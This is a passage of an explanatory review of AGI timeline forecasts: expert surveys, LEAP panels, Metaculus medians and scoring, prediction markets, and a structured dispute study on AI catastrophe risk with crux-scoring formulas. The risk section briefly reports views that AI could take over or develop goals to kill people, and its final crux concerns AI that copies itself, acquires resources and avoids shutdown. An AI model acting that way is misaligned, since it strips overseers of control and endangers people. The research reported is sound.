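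Adamczewski's other suggestion, to report the range of opinion alongside any date, is easier to accept. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Someone who hears only "2073" or "2047" would not know that a quarter of the experts gave it less than a 1% chance and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed conference authors again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of about 10%. After removing replies from people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580.

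| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024. The expected date for the automation of all occupations has moved much less steadily. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. By 2023, the answers to the same questions were 40, 70 and 100 years. Respondents have come to expect both milestones sooner since 2022, and the gap between the two is now at its smallest, though it is still several decades.

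These newly published figures reflect opinions from two years ago, before AI agents could finish a day's programming work, so they can't show what conference authors think in late 2026. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that staff at these companies tend to have shorter timelines, so underrepresenting them would make the survey's dates later than those of AI researchers as a whole.

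### One label, several events

Other surveys define the same terms differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI, which it defines as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. This excludes physical work, so the milestone is much easier to reach than the one in Grace's surveys. AI Futures Project is also known for short timelines, and the respondents had chosen to enter its forecasting exercise the year before. Nobody can tell from the two medians how much of the 12-year gap between 2030 and 2042 comes from the definition, how much from the people and how much from the date of the survey.

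In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Respondents could choose a range of years or say that AGI already existed. Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says that 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five.

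Two-thirds of this small group thought AGI existed or would arrive within about five years. Just over half also thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of them must expect that breakthrough soon. The result is hard to compare with a median date from AI Impacts because each person picked one range and gave no probabilities. A researcher who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within two years and a 60% chance of taking longer could reasonably pick any of several ranges.

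### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP's researchers have to decide what counts as the right answer, which is difficult when no official statistic exists. One of their first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

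The institute will settle the question by a vote in December 2030, when panelists will say which scenario best matches the world. The 2025 question asked them to predict what percentage would choose each scenario. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues, released on 10 November 2025, presented these numbers as probabilities, and said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist, Carla, is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects her colleagues to disagree about how to describe it and to split 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow. Another panelist, Dev, thinks the whole panel will agree on one scenario when the time comes, but isn't sure which, and gives the three scenarios chances of 23%,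 49% and 28%. If Dev answers with the average share he expects, he and Carla enter the same numbers, even though Carla thinks rapid progress has no chance.

The vote shares only loosely limit the probability of a majority. Someone who expects the rapid scenario to get 23% of the votes on average can't consistently give it more than a 46% chance of winning at least half of them, because a 46% chance of getting half the votes already accounts for the full 23%. The probability could be anywhere from zero to 46%, which is too wide a range to be much use.

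A reader of the institute's announcement raised the problem within days and compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal agreed, discussed the error with the institute and published a detailed explanation. The institute then corrected the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

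The same reader had already pointed out that the summary didn't say panelists will choose the *closest* of three descriptions, and the institute agreed to fix that too. Under this rule, panelists could pick the rapid scenario even if AI had written no prizewinning novels. The original summary had made it sound as though experts were forecasting everything on the list.

### What LEAP's date for AGI means

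In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute again used the panel as the judge of whether AGI exists, but this time it asked for a probability. Experts estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does happen before 2100.

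The definition compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals as they performed in 2025 and requires the system to be commercially available. An AI that met the standard but was used only within the company that built it wouldn't count, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect companies not to release their most advanced research systems. The panel also has to notice that a system qualifies and agree that it does, which could take a while.

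A footnote in the institute's own summary words the event differently, as the first year when a commercial AI system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human performance" is stricter than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall could be looser than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

The overall probability for each date is the conditional probability reported by the Forecasting Research Institute multiplied by the 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

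| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line from 2050 to 2065 reaches it in 2057. The real curve probably gets there slightly sooner. It takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 to rise from 50% to 75%, so it is flattening, and more of the second rise should come in the earlier years. Quoting 2050 as the year when LEAP's experts see an even chance of AGI is therefore about six or seven years too early. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, so their overall date would also be several years later.

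This calculation treats the medians as one person's answers, but they come from separate questions, and the expert in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on another. The following example shows how this can happen with three imaginary experts.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
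| Expert 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, the same as for LEAP, but the median of the experts' actual chances is only 25%. If the same numbers had been paired differently, that median could have been above 40%. 2057 is therefore a rough correction, and the panel's true median could be earlier or later.

The panelists gave a late date for AGI, but they evidently expect AI to do a day's programming long before it outperforms strong professionals in every office job. In the same wave, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028.

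The institute could replace the rough correction with an exact one. It has each panelist's answers, so it could work out each person's overall curve first and then take the median.

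## How a forecasting platform produces a median, and why it differs from expert medians

Surveys of AI researchers can be nearly two years old when they are published. A forecasting platform updates its median whenever users change their forecasts, so people who want a current date often quote Metaculus. In mid-March 2026, its users' combined forecast gave September 2032 as the median date for the first general AI system. A few weeks later, answers from LEAP's experts implied a date of about 2057. Some of this 25-year gap comes from how the questions are worded and how the answers are turned into a published date, and more of it comes from who answers.

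### Four conditions for general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and is due to close on 24 December 2199. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps a copy of the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide when the event has happened. A single software system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying hard to tell it apart from a human.
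- It controls a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a question-and-answer test covering many fields of expertise.
- It reliably solves programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

The Turing test and the robot condition each require only one successful demonstration. The best models of 2026 do much harder mathematics and programming than the other two conditions require, so the date now depends mostly on the Turing test and the robot.

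80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so the toy car condition could delay the date well past the point when AI can do most remote jobs. It also considers the definition too loose, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to work independently for long or come up with new scientific ideas. A system also doesn't count if a company keeps it to itself or if nobody organises the tests.

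Metaculus has a second question, about "weakly general AI", which has easier conditions and doesn't require a robot. Either a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers can settle it. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the stricter version. Changing the conditions moved the median by 12 years on the same platform, although the two questions may have attracted somewhat different people.

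### From one person's curve to the published date

A Metaculus user answers a date question by drawing a probability curve, which can combine up to five humps, each with its own weight. Someone as torn as Erdil was in 2023 could draw one hump in the 2030s and a broad one much later. Users can also assign probability to dates beyond the end of the range. In summer 2025, the combined forecast had 1.4% of its probability after 2199.

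A forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts into a "Community Prediction". On date questions, it averages everyone's probability curves and takes the median of the result, as Grace and colleagues do with survey answers. Recent forecasts get more weight. The site ranks forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the one in position *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 200 forecasts carry about 92% of the weight, so the forecaster count on the question's page overstates how many people's views affect the median.

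The Community Prediction gives no extra weight to users with good records. A separate "Metaculus Prediction" did, but the site retired it in November 2024. The extra weighting had made little difference. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score (a measure of error, where lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Metaculus leaves bots' forecasts out of the Community Prediction unless a question's page says otherwise. AI systems now compete with the site's best human users and took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

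### How a median moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose five people forecast when AGI will arrive, and their individual median dates are 2028, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2070. The group's median is the middle date, 2033. Two more people then join, with medians of 2027 and 2029. In order, the seven dates are 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2070, so the group's median is now 2030. It has moved three years earlier, although none of the original five changed their forecast.

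This example simplifies Metaculus's method in two ways. It weights everyone equally, whereas on Metaculus the two newcomers would together have about 47% of the weight. The weighted median would then be 2029, whatever order the first five had arrived in. The example also takes only one year from each person. Metaculus averages whole curves, so the probability that the person with a median of 2070 gives to the 2020s and 2030s also affects the result.

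The median can also change when forecasters lose interest. If the two forecasters who predict the latest dates stop visiting the site, their forecasts still count, but lose weight each time someone else submits a new one.

New forecasters may have moved the AGI question's median in 2025. Early that year, the question had 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 2030. By the summer, it had 1,741 forecasters and a median of July 2032. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 242 newcomers would have had about 95% of the weight. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, but the published totals don't show how much of the change came from their updates.

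### From 50 years away to 2032

| When | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not recorded | about 50 years away | not recorded |
| 31 October 2022 | not recorded | 2040 | not recorded |
| March 2023 | not recorded | about 2033 | not recorded |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Summer 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | not recorded |
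| 15 March 2026 | not recorded | September 2032 | not recorded |

The March 2023 figure comes from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023). Over the preceding five months, which included the release of ChatGPT, the median shifted earlier by about seven years.

During 2025 the median moved more than two years later. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over roughly the period that followed, so the median probably moved in the wrong direction. The forecast also became less certain, as the gap between the 25% and 75% dates grew from about 11.5 years to 14.

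The value for 15 March 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki's stored copy of the page. It predates METR's November report on Anthropic, which led many people to reconsider their timelines, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The median in December 2026 may well be earlier than September 2032.

### What a forecaster earns for being right

Metaculus scores forecasts so that people do best, on average, by entering what they really believe. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who thinks a yes-or-no event is 80% likely. Entering 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 28. Entering 99% earns 99 points or loses 564, for an expected loss of 34. On a date question, the score depends on how high the person's probability curve is on the date the event happens, so a very flat curve earns little and a narrow curve in the wrong place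 loses a lot.

These scores are averaged over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close. A user gets zero for the time before they joined and for the time between the event and the scheduled close. A question like "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so without the second rule, users could game it by entering nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecast later.

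Under this rule, even a good forecast can earn few points on a question that lasts 179 years. Suppose someone joins in January 2026, AGI arrives in January 2033, and the person's forecast is good enough to score 100 points throughout. They have scored for only seven of the 179 years, so their final score is about 4. As of November 2023, the median score on resolved questions with a numerical or date answer was 14. Someone who cared only about points would do better to forecast something that resolves sooner, such as next month's inflation figures.

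Forecasters who expect AGI in 2070 would have to wait 44 years for a score. They might never get one, because Metaculus cancels questions whose wording turns out not to fit what happened, which is more likely for longer-range questions. The site can appoint a council to decide the outcome of its most important questions, which lowers this risk.

### Markets that pay money

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Confident traders can bet more. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a commenter who complained that Metaculus users can't do this. The commenter felt sure that the cryptocurrency Tether wouldn't collapse in 2021 but couldn't back this with a large bet, so a stranger's guess counted just as much as the commenter's. The reply was that one vote per person also limits the influence of people who are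 confident and wrong. In a market, they can keep betting until their money runs out.

Unless a prediction market pays interest on the money that traders tie up, its prices understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a share is certain to pay $1 in 20 years and the buyer could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The share is worth only about 46 cents today, so its price looks like a probability of 46%.

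Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small play-money market that copies the Metaculus criteria. It has shown an expected date of 2036, which looks several years later than the Metaculus median, but the two groups could hold exactly the same views. An expected date is a mean, and a small chance of a very late arrival makes the mean later while barely affecting the median.

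### The platform beside other groups

The table adds forecasts from Samotsvety, the team Lifland helps lead, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date asked | Group | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Easier tests, no robot | October 2022 | Platform users | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, including a robot | October 2022 | Platform users | 2040 |
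| XPT, advanced AI | Similar tests, with a video game instead of the robot | October 2022 | About 24 experts | 2046 |
| XPT, advanced AI | Same | October 2022 | About 33 superforecasters | 2060 |
| Samotsvety | Turing test only | January 2023 | 8 superforecasters | 2038 (mean 2041) |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | December 2024 | 1,580 conference authors | 2042 |
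| AI Impacts, full automation | Every occupation | December 2024 | Conference authors | 2098 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests, including a robot | March 2026 | About 1,800 platform users | September 2032 |
| LEAP | Outperforms strong professionals in every office job, at limited cost | April–May 2026 | Experts | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP | Same | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | 2047 if before 2100 |

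80,000 Hours has a similar table that lists the same definition for the Metaculus, XPT and Samotsvety forecasts, although their definitions match only loosely. The XPT question left out the robot requirement and required the AI to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Samotsvety (2023) used only the Turing test. The AI had to compete against a person who had better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts. To pass, it had to convince at least half of the judges that it was more human than at least a third of the real humans. The team knew this definition was imperfect and told its members to follow its spirit. Samotsvety made the forecast because Epoch AI asked for an update while preparing a review of timeline research. The review rated Samotsvety's work the best of the forecasts based on judgement rather than a model.

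### Different events

The XPT provides good evidence that definitions account for much of the gap, because it asked the same people about different events. Its superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI that passed the four tests. In a follow-up survey over the next few months, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world about as much. The experts gave a median of 2046 for the tests but only a 25% chance of AGI by 2070.

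More superforecasters answered the follow-up than the original question (78 versus about 33), but those who answered both had also given 2060 for the tests. ChatGPT's release at the start of the follow-up should, if anything, have made people expect AGI sooner. Evidently the forecasters thought an AI could pass a set of tests decades before it could replace workers.

Metaculus uses a set of tests, while LEAP describes something close to the replacement of office workers, and this difference alone could explain much of the 25-year gap between them. Measuring its effect would require giving LEAP's wording to Metaculus users, or the Metaculus conditions to LEAP's experts. The robot requirement hides part of the effect because it pushes the Metaculus date later.

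### Different survey dates

Forecasts made in different years shouldn't be expected to match. Metaculus's median fell by about seven years in five months, so a survey from before ChatGPT is weak evidence of what its respondents would think a year later.

Survey dates explain very little of the current gap between Metaculus and the experts. The latest AI Impacts survey had a median of 2042, while the Metaculus median in early 2025, within a few months of that survey, was 2030. LEAP's survey began about five weeks after Longterm Wiki stored its copy of the Metaculus page, and nothing that happened in those weeks could plausibly explain a 25-year difference in estimates.

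### Who takes part

The groups' forecasts from October 2022 can be compared fairly directly. Hadshar judged the XPT conditions to be harder than those for weakly general AI on Metaculus and easier than those for general AI. If the groups had agreed, the XPT median would have fallen between 2028 and 2040. Instead, the experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Differences between the people, or the way the tournament worked, must therefore account for at least six years of the experts' gap from Metaculus and 20 years of the superforecasters' gap.

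Self-selection is the most likely cause, because people choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who expect AGI soon have more reason to find this one interesting. The site lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects, and one of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. Samotsvety warned that its members might have joined the exercise because they thought AI was important, and their dates were much closer to Metaculus's than to the XPT superforecasters'.

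All this evidence is indirect. A better test would compare regular Metaculus users who skip the AGI question with those who answer it, perhaps by paying a random sample of each group to make a forecast.

Self-selection is hard to separate from what people learn by studying the subject. In late 2022, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. By January 2023, nearly the same people gave about 50%. They said they'd had more time to weigh the arguments, had used the latest AI systems and were thinking more about what progress would look like year by year. Some still gave substantial weight to estimates based on past effort, like Davidson's. The change can't have come from new people joining, but the forecasters worried about selection in the arguments that reached them. A person who reads mostly about short timelines may learn a lot and still end up with a biased view.

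Knowledge of AI doesn't explain why Metaculus's median is earlier than the experts'. The nine AI specialists who answered the XPT question gave a median of 2046, the same as the whole expert group, which included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine specialists and they were also part of the larger group. But the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey also know the field well, and they gave later dates than Metaculus, which anyone can join. Knowledge seems to help with accuracy over short periods, since AI experts underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters did.

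Superforecasters don't consistently predict earlier or later dates than experts. In 2022, the XPT superforecasters' median was 14 years later than the experts', but in LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' conditional median was three years earlier. Samotsvety's members are also superforecasters, and their track record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolved within a year.

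### Copying and weak rewards

Metaculus acknowledges that users could get decent scores by copying the Community Prediction, the site's combined forecast. When a question opens, the site hides this forecast for a while so that the first few answers don't influence the rest. On the AGI question, this period seems to have lasted about two days in August 2020. Nearly everyone who has answered since could see the combined forecast before making their own, unless they had chosen to hide it.

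Seeing other people's answers may bring forecasters closer together. While the XPT superforecasters worked in teams, the spread of their median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. But the AI specialists' spread grew by 35% in the same tournament, so discussion doesn't always narrow disagreement.

It is unclear how much forecasters copy each other on the AGI question. Copying would make the crowd look more united than it is and slow the median's response to news. It wouldn't explain why the median is early, because it only repeats existing forecasts. The first forecasts put AGI about 50 years away, so if most people had copied them, the median could hardly have fallen as far as it did.

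The effect of weak rewards is also mostly conjecture. People who can't expect any points for a forecast may give it little thought, or use it to express hope or alarm. The XPT rewarded answers to distant questions by comparing them with other forecasters' answers, so nobody had to wait for the event. Both the tournament and its unrewarded follow-up asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.75% with rewards and 3% without. This suggests that rewards matter little to people who already take forecasting seriously, though casual visitors may be different. There is no obvious reason weak rewards would push the date earlier rather than later.

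### When a platform median can stand in for expert judgement

A platform median is a reasonable substitute for an expert median when its question describes the event that matters for the decision. An official who wants to know when a machine might pass for a human in a long conversation could learn something from the Metaculus date, but one planning for the loss of office jobs needs a question closer to LEAP's. Neither should present the Metaculus date as what experts believe, because experts who answered nearly the same question in 2022 gave a later date.

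Platforms are more useful for noticing a change in opinion than for estimating the date itself, because forecasters can update within days of a new model's release. But a reader has to check how many people joined or updated to know whether a shift in the median reflects a change in opinion. Metaculus could make this much easier by publishing a second median that covers only people who forecast both before and after the news.

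A single date also hides disagreement. If five people gave medians of 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034 and 2035, their group median would be the same as that of the original five people in the pooling example, whose dates ran from 2028 to 2070. A planner could safely prepare for the early 2030s based on the closely grouped forecasts, but not based on the widely spread ones.

Showing the 25% and 75% dates helps, but combining forecasters' probability curves can still hide their disagreement. If every forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2033, the combined probability is 50%. It is also 50% if half of them say 95% and the other half say 5%. The forecasters in the first group are all unsure, while those in the second are nearly certain and contradict each other. Only the second group has a dispute that researchers could investigate.

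Samotsvety avoided this by publishing each forecaster's numbers. Six of the eight had median dates between 2034 and 2039, and the other two had 2050 and 2060. The team's headline date of 2041 was the mean, which fell between the two groups. Without the two latest forecasters, it would have been 2037. Readers of the full table can see that most of the team roughly agreed, and which two forecasters to ask for their reasons.

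## How structured disputes search for the questions that divide people

Once a table of forecasts has shown who disagrees, researchers can bring those people together to work out why. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute first show that they can describe each other's views fairly. They then agree in advance on what evidence would move one side towards the other, often with a neutral moderator's help. Forecasters can use this method to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

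The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. Because the dispute was not about when AGI would arrive, the study bears on timelines only where participants' dates affected their view of the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues released the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in 2025.

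### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. To find 11 people concerned about AI, the institute first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. It expected the concerned group to give a risk above 10%, but three gave 10% or lower.

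Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The funder helped with recruitment, so the concerned group also partly reflects the funder's circle. But recruiting this way answered one complaint about the 2022 tournament, that few of the experts in it could make a good case for worrying about AI.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's forum became combative.

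After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. However, three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Another, who went from 65% to 55%, said the discussions had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without killing everyone.

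Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups moved so little. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other side's arguments much as that side did. But the researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

Scholars in other fields rarely change sides in these projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that the work had shown when each side's theory holds.

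### How far timelines explained the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups were almost equally confident that it would exist by 2100, but they expected very different outcomes.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
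| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but people don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20% |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| AI causes severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| AI causes severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
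| AI causes no such harm in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist by 2100 explains almost none of the dispute. If catastrophe requires powerful AI, certainty that it would exist by 2100 would raise the concerned group's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 23%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The groups could still have expected powerful AI at quite different times within the century, which would affect how long it had to do harm.

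The disagreement depended much more on how long changes would take after powerful AI arrived. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI still couldn't do, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. Three of the 11 thought AI would never displace humans as the main force shaping the future. One said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The concerned group thought human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI research, and could act through people and computer networks without robots.

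The groups look much closer over a thousand years, with a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of this comes from the definition. Severe harm included the loss of half the population, or AI making most people's lives miserable, as well as extinction. Even before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for this wider set of outcomes was only about five times the sceptics', whereas for existential catastrophe it was more than 150 times as high. Extending the period removed most of the remaining difference. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because each is a separate median.)

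The two groups disagreed about more than dates. Concerned participants thought an advanced AI would probably develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people or not to care whether they survived. Sceptics agreed this was possible but saw no good reason to think such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. The groups also remained far apart, at 32% and 1%, on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so their disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive.

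### Measuring a crux

Participants and moderators proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on. For each question, participants gave their probability that the answer would be yes and their probability of catastrophe if it was yes.

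The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. Let *p* be a person's current probability for the disputed event, *c* the chance they give the crux, and *p₁* and *p₀* what they would say after a yes and a no. Then:

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

If this equation doesn't hold, the person's forecasts are inconsistent. One sceptic noticed such an inconsistency during the project. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. That meant their current forecast was too low, so they raised it tenfold. The same equation limits how much any crux could matter to the sceptics. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would take them to 1% without contradicting themselves, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts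 for the whole 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. The first, *value of information*, is how much a person expects their forecast of the disputed event to improve once they know the answer to the crux. It uses a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what actually happens. If the right probability is *q* but the person sticks with *p*, the average loss is:

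K(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this loss over the two possible answers:

value of information = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

A crux scores zero for someone if its answer wouldn't change their mind. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a participant called Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a major role in damaging cyberattacks, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened.

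The researchers reported each result as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen. Even a low score can reflect a large change in someone's forecast. For example, a crux would score roughly 5% if someone who gave the catastrophe a 25% chance thought the crux had a one-in-five chance of resolving yes, and would lower their forecast to 6% after a yes or raise it to 30% after a no.

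The second measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. For two people with probabilities *a* and *b*, the researchers measured disagreement as:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

They then subtracted the average disagreement after the answer from the disagreement now:

value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

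Here *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. The researchers calculate *w* by converting both probabilities to odds, multiplying them, taking the square root and converting back to a probability. If the formula gives a positive value, the two should expect to end up closer together, and if it gives a negative value, further apart. The maximum value equals their current disagreement.

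### Two cruxes for AGI by 2035

Suppose A and B disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and their crux is whether AI can complete month-long research projects unaided by the end of 2028. A gives this an 80% chance and B gives it 10%. Both would put AGI by 2035 at 30% if AI reaches that milestone and 10% if it doesn't. A's overall forecast is therefore 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%, and B's is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12%. They disagree only about whether AI will reach the milestone, so finding out would bring them to the same forecast.

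Suppose A and B both give the crux question a 20% chance of resolving yes. A would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% after a yes and 17.5% after a no, so A's current forecast is 20%. B would put it at 3% after a yes and 0.5% after a no, so B's current forecast is 1%.

| | A now | B now | Gap now | Gap after a yes | Gap after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about the crux | 26% | 12% | 14 points | 0 | 0 |
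| They give the crux the same chance | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 27 points | 17 points |

In the second case, the average gap after the answer is 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 17 = 19 points, exactly what it is now. This isn't a coincidence. Each person's current probability is an average of the two they might hold later. If A and B use the same *c*, subtracting one average from the other gives:

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

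The answer will most likely narrow the gap by two points, but a one-in-five chance of widening it by eight points cancels this out, so the expected gap is the same as today's. If one of the answers would put B above A, the average size of the gap would grow. Value of discrimination also can't be positive when both people give the crux the same chance. Here it is negative, with disagreement expected to increase by about 7%, because B's fall from 1% to 0.5% is a large change on this measure.

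People who want to settle a dispute should therefore look for events that one side expects and the other doesn't. Such a crux may still provide little information about the disputed event. The first crux removes all of the disagreement between A and B, but its value of information is less than 4% of the maximum for each of them, so both would still be very unsure whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

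### The cruxes participants found

The table shows some of the questions, all with deadlines around 2030. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'.

| Question | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
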